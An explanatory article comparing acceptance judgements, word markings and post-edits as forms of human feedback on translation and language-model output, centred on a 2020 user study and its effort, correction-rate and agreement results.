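# Marking versus post-editing: how the format of human feedback shapes the quality signal

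## What an acceptance judgement, a marking and a post-edit each record

People can give feedback on an AI system's output through an acceptance judgement, a marking or a post-edit. An acceptance judgement is a yes-or-no verdict on a whole output, such as accept or reject, or a thumbs up or down. A marking flags the wrong words or spans without giving replacements. A post-edit is the output after a person has corrected it by inserting, deleting, replacing or moving words. An annotator is anyone who gives this feedback, whether a company hired them to do it or they are using the system for their own work.

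Developers use this feedback to assess how good a system is, whether a new version is better than the old one, and how much human work a text still needs. They also train models on it, for instance by making accepted outputs more likely and flagged words less likely, or by treating the post-edit as the text the model should have written. Feedback that suits one use may not suit the other. For example, a sentence that a translator has completely rewritten may be an excellent training example but a poor guide to how bad the draft was.

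Much of the direct evidence on how the formats differ comes from machine translation, but people now give the same kinds of feedback on language models. *onPanda* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes an annotation tool that combines an acceptance judgement, a marking and a post-edit. The annotator decides whether a response is acceptable. If it isn't, they find the first wrong token (a word or piece of a word) and replace it, and the model continues from there. Annotators have made about 388,000 such corrections with the tool in production work.

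### One sentence, four responses

A translation system translated the English sentence "It was a thick forest" as "Es war ein dicker Wald". The German is grammatical, and only one word needed changing, because "dick" describes something like a thick wall, while a thick forest is "dicht" (dense). A participant in a user study by Kreutzer, Berger and Riezler (2020) corrected the sentence to "Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald", which is closer to "What we had here was a dense forest". Their paper, *Correct Me If You Can*, gives this as an example of over-editing, meaning a change to text that was already adequate.

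That post-edit is real, but the marking and the minimal repair in the table are hypothetical. They show what a sparing annotator might have done with the same sentence.

| Response | What the annotator hands in | Correction rate | HTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acceptance judgement | "accept" or "reject" | none | none |
| Marking (hypothetical) | a flag on "dicker" | 1/5 = 0.20 | none |
| Minimal repair (hypothetical) | Es war ein dichter Wald | 1/5 = 0.20 | 1/5 = 0.20 |
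| Post-edit (real) | Es handelte sich um einen dichten Wald | 3/5 = 0.60 | 5/7 = 0.71 |

The correction rate is the share of words in the output that the annotator marked as wrong or changed in the post-edit. HTER, short for human-targeted translation edit rate, is the minimum number of edits needed to turn the output into its post-edit, divided by the length of the post-edit. This example has five edits: "war" becomes "handelte", "sich" and "um" are inserted, "ein" becomes "einen", and "dicker" becomes "dichten". The correction rate counts only the three replacements, because the inserted words are not part of the original output.

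The five edits came from only two decisions. The annotator corrected a wrong adjective and also preferred a different construction. That preference required the other edits, since "um" takes the accusative and "ein" had to become "einen". Neither score distinguishes correcting the mistake from applying the preference.

### How HTER and agreement work

*A Study of Translation Edit Rate with Targeted Human Annotation* (Snover, Dorr and colleagues, 2006) introduced HTER. Inserting, deleting or replacing a word counts as one edit. So does a shift, which moves a run of words of any length any distance. Finding the minimum number of edits with shifts allowed is computationally intractable, so their program searches greedily. It keeps making the shift that saves the most other edits until no shift helps, then counts the insertions, deletions and replacements still needed. Punctuation marks count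 as words. With the full stop included, the forest post-edit would score 5/8, or 0.63, and the minimal repair 1/6, or 0.17.

HTER's denominator has changed since 2006. Snover and colleagues divided by the average length of reference translations that human translators had made without seeing the machine's version. They worried that "crafty annotators could favor long targeted references" to bring their scores down. The 2020 study had one reference for the forest sentence, "Auf der Insel war dichter Wald" ("On the island there was dense forest"). It has six words, so the post-edit would score 5/6, or 0.83, under the original rule. The formula in *From Handcrafted Features to LLMs* (2024), a survey of translation quality estimation, divides by the number of words in the post-edit, as most current work does. HTER figures from different periods are therefore not strictly comparable.

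"Fewest" in the definition means the fewest edits between two fixed texts, the output and whatever the annotator wrote. The program doesn't check whether a lighter repair would have been enough. Snover and colleagues therefore trained their annotators to keep edits down and showed them a running edit count. They warned that annotators without that incentive would produce much higher scores. Ordinary post-editing doesn't include this training. In *Machine Translation Human Evaluation* (2018), Bentivogli, Cettolo and colleagues examined professional post-edits of nine translation systems' versions of the same 603 sentences. For about a third of the sentences, the text closest to a system's output was a post-edit of some other system's output. Counting edits to the closest of the nine post-edits cut the Dutch–German score from 30.0% to 23.8%. So even professionals often make more edits than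 an acceptable repair needs, and these extra edits raise the system's HTER score.

Agreement is how far annotators match each other, or match themselves when they annotate the same item again. The usual statistic is Krippendorff's alpha, which is one minus the ratio of observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, chance-level agreement gives 0, and systematic disagreement gives a negative number. To compare markings with post-edits on one scale, Kreutzer and colleagues first reduced each annotated sentence to its correction rate. The rate doesn't record which words were flagged, so if one annotator flags "dicker" and another flags "Wald", both annotations score 0.20 and count as complete agreement. Studies that compare labels word by word set a stricter test, so their agreement figures mean something different.

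### Why one reviewer can give different verdicts

The same person can accept the forest sentence, mark one word of it as a fault and change three words when post-editing it, without contradicting themselves. An acceptance judgement records whether the text is good enough for some purpose, and "dicker Wald" might be good enough for a casual reader but not for a published subtitle. A marking records where the person sees faults. A post-edit records the text as the person thinks it should be, and someone already typing has little reason to change only the faults. Bentivogli and colleagues similarly distinguish direct quality scores, which reflect general quality for a reader, from post-edits, which reflect how useful the draft was to a translator.

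The gap is clearest for severity. *MLQE-PE* (Fomicheva, Sun and colleagues, 2020) includes a Chinese translation in which a caged man rubs a rusted "pub" instead of rusted bars. Raters gave it 33 out of 100, but its HTER was only 0.33 because the repair was small. Another translation, literal but faithful, scored 73 and had an HTER of 1.00 because the translator recast the whole sentence. Markings don't record severity either, so a flag on "pub" looks the same as a flag on "dicker".

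Markings and post-edits differ partly because of how errors are counted. *The Eval4NLP Shared Task on Explainable Quality Estimation* (Fomicheva, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2021) asked annotators to rate translations and highlight the words that explained any rating short of perfect. The same translations had already been post-edited, and software had used the edits to tag words as errors. Annotators highlighted 18% of the words in the Estonian–English translations and 13% in the Romanian–English ones, while the software tagged 26% and 22%. The software tagged more words partly because fixing a single error can mean changing several related words.

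An extreme case in that dataset is "Serbian troops started pursuing Austria on 20 August in withdrawal". Most highlighters flagged "Austria", "in" and "withdrawal". The post-editor moved the date to the front of the sentence, among other changes, and because the tagging software could not represent a move, it labelled every word an error. The overall percentages do not isolate the effect of format, however, because different people did the two jobs and the guidelines told highlighters to flag only what was needed to justify the score. A word also counted as flagged only if a majority chose it, which tends to lower the total.

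In long language-model responses, a false claim often recurs and a post-editor has to fix it each time, so one underlying error produces many edits. In onPanda, the annotator corrects only the first occurrence, and the model's continuation tends to stay consistent with the fix. Yang and colleagues attribute part of their annotators' time savings to this. The median time per prompt was 330 seconds with onPanda and 681 with post-editing. That comparison covered only three annotators and 21 prompts, and the tools differed in more than the feedback format.

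The reviewer may also have had no settled verdict before the question arrived. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, apply sixty years of behavioural research to the ratings that developers use to train language models. People often construct a preference on the spot from whatever the question makes salient. In the classic preference reversal, someone picks A over B but then rates B higher. Ghafouri and colleagues expect judgements to be more stable where one response is clearly better, and less stable on open-ended or value-laden matters.

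Their argument concerns ratings and choices, so applying it to edits is an inference, but the forest sentence fits. Most German speakers would confirm on any day that "dicker" is wrong, but a preference for "Es handelte sich um" over "Es war" may exist only because an editing box was open. Evidence from language models gives some support to this. In *Peering Through Preferences* (2023), ratings and rankings of the same pairs of responses contradicted each other in about 60% of cases. Tied ratings account for a good part of that, since when the ratings did separate two responses, the rankings agreed with them more often than not.

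### How much each format can carry

An acceptance judgement carries at most one bit, because there are only two possible answers. Word markings on an output of *n* words carry at most *n* bits, one for each word. The five-word forest sentence therefore has 32 possible patterns of flags. If annotators could also flag gaps where something is missing, they would have *n* + 1 more places to mark, including the positions before the first word and after the last. That raises the maximum to 2*n* + 1 bits, or 11 for the forest sentence. *Quality Estimation without Human-labeled Data* (2021) describes this scheme of word tags and gap tags, which translation researchers already use, though they usually derive the tags from post-edits.

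A post-edit has no fixed limit on the information it can record, since the annotator can write any words at any length. Choosing even one replacement word from a vocabulary of 30,000 takes almost 15 bits, more than all the possible flags on the forest sentence combined.

These figures are maximums, and real feedback carries much less information. An annotator who accepts 95% of outputs supplies about 0.29 bits per verdict on average, because the verdict is nearly always predictable. If annotators flag 13% of words, as in the Romanian–English data, each word yields at most 0.56 bits.

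More importantly, a post-edit can record the annotator's preferences as well as problems with the output. Four of the five edits to the forest sentence reflect taste in phrasing, so the single flag on "dicker" is more useful for measuring quality than the longer, more detailed post-edit. For training, the post-edit has an advantage because it supplies "dicht", whereas the flag leaves the model to find that word itself, but the post-edit also introduces an unnecessary construction.

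Unmarked text is also ambiguous. CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, had people highlight spans they liked or disliked in long language-model answers, tick reasons for each, and say which of two answers was better. This gave far more material than the one-bit choice alone and took only 9% longer (455 seconds per pair against 419). Agreement was moderate on the choice between answers but negligible on the exact spans. CH-Wang and colleagues don't read the low span agreement as active disagreement, because they hadn't asked annotators to mark every good and bad passage, and an annotator might well endorse someone else's mark. That seems right, but it means the annotator may have approved an unmarked word, overlooked it or not bothered to mark it. The *n*-bit ceiling assumes that every unflagged word is fine, which is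 justified only if annotators were told to mark every error.

### From simulated markings to human ones

Researchers were counting the keystrokes in post-edits by 1994, and HTER, the edit-based score now in use, followed in 2006. Markings came later, and at first researchers simulated them by comparing machine translations with existing reference translations. Benjamin Marie and Aurélien Max (2015) did this, as did Domingo, Peris and Casacuberta (2017), in *Segment-Based Interactive-Predictive Machine Translation*, and Petrushkov, Khadivi and Matusov (2018), in *Learning from Chunk-based Feedback in Neural Machine Translation*. Their simulated users marked the correct parts of a translation, not the wrong ones. Marie and Max wanted to improve the translations, while Domingo and colleagues wanted to reduce the translator's work in producing a finished text, so their simulated users could also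 delete words and had to supply a correction in every round.

Petrushkov and colleagues reduced the marking to one binary value per word: 1 for correct, 0 for wrong or unrated. They knew of no public dataset of such feedback from people, so they wrote rules to simulate it. The simplest rule marked a word correct if it appeared anywhere in the reference. In the forest sentence, that rule would mark "war" and "Wald" correct but not "Es", "ein" or "dicker", though "Es" and "ein" are correct. On their English–Spanish data, the simulated users marked only 40% of words correct. Kreutzer and colleagues judged this kind of simulation overly harsh, and their 2020 user study was the first to collect markings from people and train a translation model on them.

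## A controlled comparison of marking and post-editing

The 2020 user study by Kreutzer and colleagues is still the most direct comparison of marking and post-editing, because the same people used both formats on translations from the same system. Participants took about five times as long to post-edit a sentence as to mark one, and they changed more than twice as many words as they marked. They also agreed with each other more when post-editing, though this may partly reflect how the researchers measured agreement.

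### How the study worked

Ten people took part, all native German speakers with advanced English. Eight were studying translation or interpreting and two were studying computational linguistics. They worked online for a flat fee of €100 and took two to four and a half hours, not counting breaks. Each annotated about 300 English-to-German translations of sentences from TED talks: 100 by marking, 100 by post-editing and 100 in a format they chose for each sentence.

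The translations came from a general-purpose neural system that the researchers wanted to adapt to TED talks. The system was far weaker than current ones. For example, it translated "He killed 63 percent of the Hazara population" as "Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara", roughly "He died 63 percent of the population Hazara". Before the study began, the researchers removed every output that exactly matched the existing human translation, to avoid paying people to check sentences that were clearly fine.

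Annotators saw one English sentence at a time, with its German translation and an instruction. To mark, they clicked on the incorrect words or dragged the pointer across them. To post-edit, they deleted, inserted and replaced words or parts of words. They couldn't use dictionaries or go back to a sentence after submitting it.

The sentences came from 30 talks. The researchers split each talk into a beginning, a middle and an end, and gave each part to one annotator in one format. Each format received a part of every talk, so a difficult talk affected all of them, and no annotator saw the same talk twice. However, no sentence in the main data has both a marking and a post-edit, so the study compares averages over different sentences. Automatic scores suggested that the system's translations were about equally good in each portion.

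To measure agreement, the researchers also had all ten annotators work on the same 15 sentences from another short talk. The annotators saw these sentences more than once, so the researchers could compare each person's answers with their earlier ones.

*Reinforcement Learning for Machine Translation* (Kreutzer, 2020), a doctoral thesis with a chapter on the same study, gives the exact word counts. The table combines them with the other main results.

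| Result | Marking | Post-editing | Annotator's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks and keystrokes per character | 0.03 | 0.6 | – |
| Words marked or changed | 2,197 of 17,597 (12.5%) | 4,652 of 17,845 (26.1%) | 3,520 of 17,937 (19.6%) |
| Sentences left untouched | 273 (26.2%) | 3 (0.29%) | – |
| Alpha between annotators | 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| Alpha for one annotator's repeats (average) | 0.52 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

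### Time and effort

Post-editing a sentence took about five times as long as marking it and needed 42 more clicks and keystrokes. Per character, post-editors made 20 times as many clicks and keystrokes as markers. The gap in time is probably smaller than the gap in actions because markers still have to read both sentences and decide what is wrong, which takes time but no clicks.

Kreutzer and colleagues separated the effect of the format from other influences by fitting a linear mixed-effects model, a regression in which each annotator, talk and length group has its own baseline. In this model, post-editing took 42 seconds longer per sentence than marking (p = 0.01). Of these three factors, length affected the time most, with translations of more than about 176 characters taking around six times as long as shorter ones. Differences between annotators affected the time least, but they had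 the largest effect on the number of clicks and keystrokes relative to the sentence's length.

If post-editing a sentence took 42 seconds longer than marking it, and five times as long, then marking took roughly 10 seconds a sentence and post-editing a little over 50. At that pace, the 300 sentences would take about two and a half hours, which fits the times participants needed.

The paper's conclusion and the thesis both say that marking required "several orders of magnitude less human annotation effort", but the measurements don't support this. Marking saved less than one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) in time and slightly more than one in actions.

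Post-editors also spent some of the extra time making more changes. They changed 2.1 times as many words as markers flagged, so they spent about 2.3 times as long per word, not counting the words they inserted. Marking therefore takes about a fifth as long as post-editing per sentence reviewed, but about half as long per word flagged or changed.

### How much each format found wrong

Markers flagged about two words per sentence on average, and post-editors changed four or five. Markers left about one sentence in four untouched, but post-editors left only one in 345. One translation that a post-editor left unchanged was "Ich bin ein nomadischer Künstler", for "I am a nomadic artist".

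A developer who treats untouched outputs as accepted would infer from the markings that about a quarter of the system's translations were usable, but from the post-edits that almost none were.

The untouched sentences account for only part of the gap in correction rates. If those sentences were of average length, markers flagged about 17% of the words in the sentences where they flagged anything. Post-editors changed 26%, so they also found more fault within sentences.

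Kreutzer and colleagues gave two reasons: annotators could not mark a missing word or a word-order problem, and post-editors tended to over-edit. The first reason explains less than it might seem to, because inserting a missing word doesn't raise the correction rate. Missing words can still explain some of the sentences that markers left untouched, since a marker who sees no other fault has nothing to click on, while a post-editor types the word in. Word order can also affect the correction rate, because software that doesn't recognise a move counts it as a deletion and an insertion.

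The instructions may have widened the gap. The researchers asked markers to mark the incorrect words but asked post-editors to correct the translation, and didn't ask anyone to keep edits to a minimum. When Snover and colleagues introduced HTER, however, they trained their annotators to make as few edits as possible. Pay probably doesn't explain the extra edits. Annotators received a flat fee, so they earned more per hour by typing less, yet they changed nearly every sentence.

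### Agreement between annotators

The higher agreement on post-edits surprised the researchers because people can rewrite a sentence in many ways, which gives post-editors more room to differ than markers. But alpha here compares only the correction rates of whole sentences, which removes most of that variety. Kreutzer acknowledges that the statistic ignores insertions and doesn't capture whether people made the same edits. An alpha of 0.54 therefore means that post-editors agreed moderately on how much of each sentence to change.

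Kreutzer also points out that markings covered a smaller share of the text, so their scores naturally varied less. A narrow spread of scores can lower alpha even when annotators differ from each other no more than before. The formula shows why:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement between scores for the same sentence, and D_e is the disagreement expected by chance, which depends on how much scores vary across the whole set. Researchers choose how to measure the distance between two scores, as *Sparse Probability of Agreement* (2022) explains. For numerical scores, they usually use the squared difference. D_o / D_e is then roughly the variance among annotators on one sentence divided by the total variance.

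Suppose annotators' scores for a sentence have a standard deviation of 0.10 around that sentence's average. If the sentence averages have a standard deviation of 0.11, the ratio is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.11²) = 0.45 and alpha is 0.55. If the sentence averages have a standard deviation of only 0.05, the ratio is 0.10² / (0.10² + 0.05²) = 0.80 and alpha is 0.20, even though the annotators differ just as much. These standard deviations are invented, but the resulting alphas are close to the study's 0.54 and 0.20, so a narrower spread of sentence averages could in principle account for the whole difference.

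The same effect occurs with labels. For *PIVOTSBench* (2026), a test of how well AI models understand relationships between people, three annotators labelled several aspects of each relationship. On one aspect they agreed exactly 86% of the time, but alpha was only 0.64. Across all aspects, exact agreement was slightly lower, at 84%, but alpha was higher, at 0.81. When most items receive the same label, chance alone produces little disagreement, so a few real disagreements lower alpha a lot.

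However, a narrow spread lowers alpha only if the differences between annotators shrink less than the spread does. If markers had flagged half the words that post-editors changed in every sentence, alpha would have stayed the same, because both terms in the formula would have shrunk by the same factor. For markings, the differences probably shrank less than the spread, because the scores are coarse. In a typical 17-word sentence, one extra flag raises the score by 0.06, which is almost half the average score for markings but less than a quarter of the average for post-edits. We can't tell from the published alphas how much of the gap comes from this, but the data are public, so anyone could calculate the two terms separately.

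When annotators chose the format themselves, alpha between them was 0.47, close to the figure for post-editing. Agreement was this high even though they mostly chose marking and comparing one person's marking with another's post-edit should have reduced it. This makes it harder to conclude that marking is inherently unreliable. However, the annotators may have remembered the 15 sentences by then, or 15 sentences may be too few for a precise alpha.

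Memory also makes the figures for repeated sentences harder to interpret. The researchers told annotators that some sentences would reappear and asked them to be consistent. Annotators may remember a sentence they retyped more easily than one in which they clicked on two words, which would favour post-editing. The ten annotators also varied widely in how consistently they marked, with an average alpha of 0.52 and a standard deviation of 0.28, compared with 0.82 and 0.17 for post-editing.

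Later work by some of the same researchers suggests that low agreement on how much to mark isn't limited to students. Berger, Riezler and colleagues (2024), in *Prompting Large Language Models with Human Error Markings for Self-Correcting Machine Translation*, hired three professional translators to mark errors in a language model's translations of software documentation. On the 43 sentences that all three annotated in a trial round, alpha was 0.31 for the share of words marked and 0.47 for whether each word was wrong. The word-by-word alpha can be higher, even though annotators have to pick the same words, because each alpha is relative to its own level of chance disagreement. The 2020 study calculated alpha only for the share, so its figure of 0.20 may understate how well markers agreed on which words were wrong.

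### Which format annotators chose

When annotators could choose, they marked 61.9% of the sentences. But in the final questionnaire, six of the ten said they generally preferred post-editing. All ten said they were faster at marking, so the flat fee may explain part of the contradiction, because someone could prefer post-editing and still mark most sentences to finish sooner.

The most common rule the annotators described was to post-edit when words were missing or out of order and to mark when individual words were wrong. Marking a wrong word is less work than finding the right one, but a missing word can't be marked. One annotator post-edited short translations and marked long ones. Three others generally preferred marking, and one generally preferred post-editing.

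Annotators agreed on the format for the repeated sentences only about as often as expected by chance (alpha = −0.008). If they had shared a rule and applied it in the same way, they should have agreed more often. Personal habits can explain some of the disagreement, since a person who nearly always marks and a person who nearly always post-edits will usually choose differently, whatever the sentence. People may also have applied the same rule differently because they saw different faults in the same translation.

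The correction rates give only weak evidence that annotators sorted sentences by difficulty. The rate for post-edited sentences was 30.2% when annotators chose the format and 26.1% when the researchers assigned it. Kreutzer sees this as consistent with the stated rules. But if annotators had kept the worst translations for post-editing, the ones left for marking should have been better than average, and their correction rate also rose, from 12.5% to 13.7%.

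Letting annotators choose the format therefore makes the scores harder to interpret. The same sentence might score 14% or 30% depending on which format the annotator preferred, and that choice reveals little about the sentence.

### How far the design supports these results

Every annotator post-edited first, then marked, then chose. By the time they started marking, they had practised on about 100 sentences and learned the system's typical mistakes, which would make marking look faster than it is. They might also have flagged fewer words because they were tired, or tolerant of faults they had already fixed many times. Alternating the order between annotators would have removed the problem.

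The choice phase partly tests whether fatigue or tolerance caused the drop from 26% to 12.5%. If so, correction rates for post-edits should also have been low in this final phase, but post-editors changed 30% of the words, while markers flagged 14%. Annotators chose those sentences themselves, so the comparison isn't fully controlled, but the order of the phases can't easily explain a gap that persisted when people used both formats in the same phase. Kreutzer and colleagues didn't report times for the choice phase by format, so there is no similar check on the fivefold difference in speed.

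Ten annotators is a small sample. The mixed-effects model has a separate baseline for each person but only one estimate, shared by everyone, of how much switching format changes the time taken. This can make the result look more certain than it is. A difference as large as fivefold would probably remain under a more cautious analysis, but the exact ratio might change. The researchers also reported no significance test for the correction rates. The gap is too large to be explained by chance in which sentences went to which format, but a few very lenient markers could have widened it.

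The annotators were students, according to both the paper's description of the participants and *HumanMT*, Heidelberg University's public release of the data, although the paper's introduction calls them junior professional translators. Experienced translators might post-edit faster, which would narrow the time gap. They might also make fewer unnecessary changes, although Bentivogli and colleagues found that professionals often make unnecessary edits too.

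Annotators judged the sentences one at a time, without the video or the full transcript. The sentences appeared in their original order, so annotators could remember earlier ones but couldn't look back to check what a pronoun referred to. This affected both formats, though perhaps not equally, since a post-editor who isn't sure what a sentence means still has to write something.

Removing the outputs that matched the human translation made the system look worse in both formats. In ordinary use, annotators would see these sentences too, and would probably leave many of them alone. The study therefore can't show how often post-editors would leave a correct translation untouched in everyday work, which limits how far the 0.29% figure applies, especially to a modern system that gets most sentences right.

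The most important gap is that nobody independently counted the errors. If the true share of wrong words was 12%, the markers were about right and the post-editors made many needless changes. If it was 26%, the markers missed about half the problems. The true figure could also lie between or outside these two.

The researchers compared the post-edits with the existing human translations. The post-edits scored 2.1 points higher than the unedited text on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, and 1 point better on translation edit rate, which counts the edits needed to turn one text into the other. Post-editors changed about a quarter of the words, but this brought the text closer to the human translation by only about one edit per 100 words. This small gain doesn't prove that most changes were unnecessary, because a good correction can differ from an independent translation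 in almost every word. The researchers warned against relying on this comparison for the same reason.

They also inspected examples by hand and found both over-editing and errors that post-editors had missed. They had picked examples that differed from the human translations, so the sample doesn't show how common either problem was. The study therefore shows that marking and post-editing lead to different quality judgments, but not which judgments are more accurate. A follow-up could settle this by planting known errors in correct translations and counting how many of the errors annotators find in each format, and how many correct words they flag or change.

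### Later comparisons with language models

No published study appears to have repeated the 2020 design on language-model responses, but several have tested parts of it. The results for marking have been fairly consistent. In the main round of the 2024 study by Berger and colleagues, the three professionals marked 10%, 19% and 9% of the words on average and left 36%, 23% and 38% of the sentences unmarked. The students in 2020 had marked 12.5% of the words and left 26% of the sentences unmarked. This similarity is encouraging because the system, subject matter and annotators' experience all differed, but the 2024 study had no post-editing for comparison.

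It also suggests that instructions matter a lot. Berger and colleagues told annotators to mark only words they would edit, delete or move when post-editing. After the trial round, they discussed the results with each annotator. The first annotator's average marking rate then fell from 25% to 10% and the third's from 17% to 9%, while the second's rose from 17% to 19%. The main round used different sentences, which may explain part of these changes. Still, the first annotator's rate changed by about as much as the gap between marking and post-editing in 2020.

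The fivefold saving in time is less likely to hold for long responses, because people spend more of their time reading. CH-Wang and colleagues found that highlighting spans took little extra time, which shows that marking can be quick for someone who has to read the text closely anyway. They didn't test post-editing, though, so we can't calculate the ratio of marking time to post-editing time from their figures.

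In their test of onPanda, Yang and colleagues compared post-editing with onPanda's token correction and with ranking four responses. They rotated the order of the three methods, which the 2020 study did not do. The median time for post-editing was about twice that for either alternative, but the mean times, which give more weight to difficult prompts, were much closer, at 711 seconds for post-editing, 684 for ranking and 516 for token correction. The three annotators also rated post-editing as the most demanding, at 6.8 out of 10, compared with 5.4 for ranking and 3.1 for token correction. Most annotators in the 2020 study said they preferred post-editing, but they were correcting single sentences, and marking, the alternative, didn't let them fix anything.

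That experiment also offers weak evidence that people accept fewer language-model responses when they are editing them. Post-editors left only one of 21 responses unchanged. When annotators instead ranked four responses to each prompt, they judged the best one good enough to use as a training example for 11 of the 21 prompts (52%). Having four candidates improves the odds, but if one response in 21 were acceptable and the four were independent, only about 18% of prompts would have an acceptable candidate. With so few prompts, though, chance could account for the difference.

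Small changes in how researchers ask for a judgement can affect the answer. In *Peering Through Preferences*, annotators rated responses on the same 1-to-7 scale, sometimes one at a time and sometimes in pairs. The two sets of ratings led to inconsistent comparisons in 58% of 500 cases. The paper suggests that people pay attention to different qualities when they see two responses together. If so, the gap between marking and post-editing may come partly from what each task makes people notice, as well as from what the interface lets them record.

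The closest later comparison, by Shahriari, Hashky and colleagues (2026), tested written feedback on a vision-language model's descriptions of short video clips. Participants watched the clips and checked the descriptions in one of four ways: answering yes or no, selecting the wrong words, replacing the wrong words, or writing free text, which allowed them to rewrite the whole description. Each participant used only one method, so practice with one format couldn't affect another.

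Shahriari and colleagues measured feedback quality as well as time, which addresses the main gap in the 2020 study. Free text took longer than the simpler methods and often gave better feedback, but more effort didn't always improve quality. The descriptions were short statements that people could check against a video, so errors are easier to define there than in a translation or an open-ended answer, where a change may reflect the annotator's taste.

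## How the interface limits and steers feedback

An interface can make feedback incomplete by giving annotators no way to report a problem they have noticed. It can also shift their judgement, for example when a highlight or a suggested answer changes what they notice or choose to report.

### Problems that annotators could not mark

In the 2020 translation study, annotators could only mark words that were already in the output. Kreutzer and colleagues illustrate this limit with the sentence about the Hazara population, "Er starb 63 Prozent der Bevölkerung Hazara". An annotator can flag "starb" ("died"), which should mean "killed". But to correct the last two words, one would have to add a word between them or use the compound "Hazara-Bevölkerung", which reverses their order. Flagging "Bevölkerung" or "Hazara" would wrongly suggest that the word itself was a mistranslation.

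A translation can also lose part of the meaning and still read well. The system left out "ordinarily" when it translated "They would ordinarily support fish and other wildlife" into German, and this error could not be traced to any word in the output.

Missing context could also hide an error. The post-editor who left "Ich bin ein nomadischer Künstler" unchanged could not have known that the speaker was apparently a woman, though the existing human translation uses the feminine "Künstlerin". Pronouns caused similar trouble. In "Each year, it sends up a new generation of shoots", the German "es" is correct only if "it" refers to a neuter noun. If a later sentence made the noun clear, the annotator could no longer change the answer.

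In the final survey, annotators asked for more of the surrounding text, a display of their progress and a way to change earlier answers. For marking, they also wanted a way to mark missing parts and areas that needed reordering.

### How later schemes record omissions and severity

Translation researchers already had a more detailed scheme, Multidimensional Quality Metrics (MQM), which dates from 2014. Annotators highlight each error, choose its type from a list and rate its severity, usually as minor or major. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) proposed a simpler version, ESA. It drops the error types but keeps the severity ratings, and annotators finish by scoring the whole translation from 0 to 100. They also see the whole document, which gives them the context that was missing in 2020.

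The interface adds the word "MISSING" after each translation, and annotators mark omissions by flagging it as they would any other word. In the tutorial, a German sentence meaning "The dog ran outside" is translated as "The walked outside", and annotators have to flag the tag as a major error and give the translation 5%. The flag shows that something is missing and how much it matters, but not what it is or where it belongs. Kocmi and colleagues chose the tag instead of asking people to highlight the untranslated words in the source, so that the scheme would also work for translations of audio and video.

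Their results suggest that omissions matter a lot to annotators. The more often annotators flagged omissions, the lower they scored the translation, with a correlation of −0.45. That is close to the −0.52 for major errors and much stronger than the −0.20 for minor ones. These figures may overlap, because an omission can also count as a major error. Even so, a marking tool that can't record omissions probably misses a good part of what drives people's overall judgements.

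Other projects record more about each omission. In *SiniticMTError* (2025), a dataset of translations into Chinese and related languages, annotators type the missing content into an editing box and then highlight it. This shows what is missing and where it goes, but the annotator has to find the right words, an effort that marking normally saves. Under the guide in *Quantifying the Impact of Translation Errors on Multilingual LLM Evaluation* (2026), annotators highlight the corresponding source text where there is any, make a minimal post-edit, and then say whether they have captured all the important errors. A "yes" gives developers some reason to treat the unmarked words as approved.

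Word order errors remain awkward to mark. Under ESA's instructions, annotators need only highlight the rough area of an error, and *Pearmut* (2026), a newer annotation tool, gives similar advice. An annotator can therefore highlight a jumbled phrase without deciding which word is out of place, but the highlight doesn't show that the problem is word order.

A missing-content tag should be the easiest of these methods to use with language models. An answer to an open question has no source text to highlight, but a reader can still report that it leaves out an important warning.

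ESA's overall score gives annotators a second way to register a problem, and some seem to use it instead of marking. As an attention check, Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words, as in "He postponed the meeting squirrels tense". ESA annotators gave the damaged version a lower score 86% of the time but highlighted the random words only 56% of the time. MQM annotators, who had no score to give, highlighted them 76% of the time. Different people used the two schemes, so the interface may not explain the whole difference. Still, a developer who kept only the ESA highlights would lose some of the problems annotators had noticed.

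### What the extra detail costs

The typical annotator took 34 seconds per segment with ESA and 49 with MQM. MQM doesn't ask for an overall score, so choosing error types seems to take longer than scoring. Even ESA took about three times as long as marking did in 2020 (about ten seconds per sentence), although the texts, annotators and instructions all differed.

In *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation*, Popov, Negodin and colleagues (2026) argue that these schemes are still too crude and that annotators work too fast. They count 36 subcategories in MQM's core list and about 200 in the full version, but only two commonly used severity levels. Their scheme has a much shorter list of error types, five severity levels, and separate scores for accuracy and fluency.

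When 13 professional translators marked errors in English–Russian translations on a severity scale with a level between minor and major, they placed about 27% of the errors at that middle level. A two-level scheme forces annotators to round these errors up or down, which can change the result considerably. Under the usual MQM formula, a major error adds five penalty points and a minor one adds one. Popov and colleagues counted the middle level as minor, which gives an average penalty of about 11.3 points per segment. Counting it as major would raise the penalty for the same translations to about 16.3.

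They also compared their annotations with two sets made using ESA, one from the 2024 Conference on Machine Translation and one from their own in-house evaluators.

| Annotators and scheme | Median time per segment | Errors per segment |
|---|---|---|
| Conference annotators, ESA | 34 seconds | 0.65 |
| In-house evaluators, ESA | 2.46 minutes | 3.34 |
| Professional translators, five-level scheme | 6.31 minutes | 4.66 |

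The first two groups used almost the same interface and instructions, but the in-house evaluators found five times as many errors. Popov and colleagues conclude that the choice of annotators may matter more than the scheme. The 34-second figure may not apply to the conference's Russian annotators, since it is identical to the ESA median in Kocmi and colleagues' English–German study.

In that earlier study, MQM annotators marked 0.53 errors per segment, while a different group using MQM had marked 3.37 in the same translations. A better interface lets people report more, but how much they report depends heavily on who they are and how carefully they work. None of these comparisons had an independent count of the real errors, so we can't assume that more marks are more accurate.

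### How highlights steer post-editing

Some translation tools highlight words that software considers suspicious, to help the translator find errors. To test whether this works, van Tellingen, Ranka and colleagues (2026), in *Smarter edits?*, asked eight professional translators to post-edit English–Dutch machine translations in four conditions:

- no highlights
- highlights from a model that estimates translation quality
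- highlights wherever a language model's corrected version differed from the draft
- the same highlights, with the language model's correction available to insert with a click.

Each translator edited eight texts of about 200 words, two in each condition. The researchers varied which texts appeared in which condition so that difficult texts wouldn't put any one condition at a disadvantage.

Neither highlights nor suggestions produced a significant gain in speed or overall quality, but both seemed to help translators fix serious errors. The researchers had planted two such errors in each text, for example by changing a negation or omitting important information. Translators fixed 62.5% of these without highlights, 90.6% with either kind of highlight and 84.4% with suggestions.

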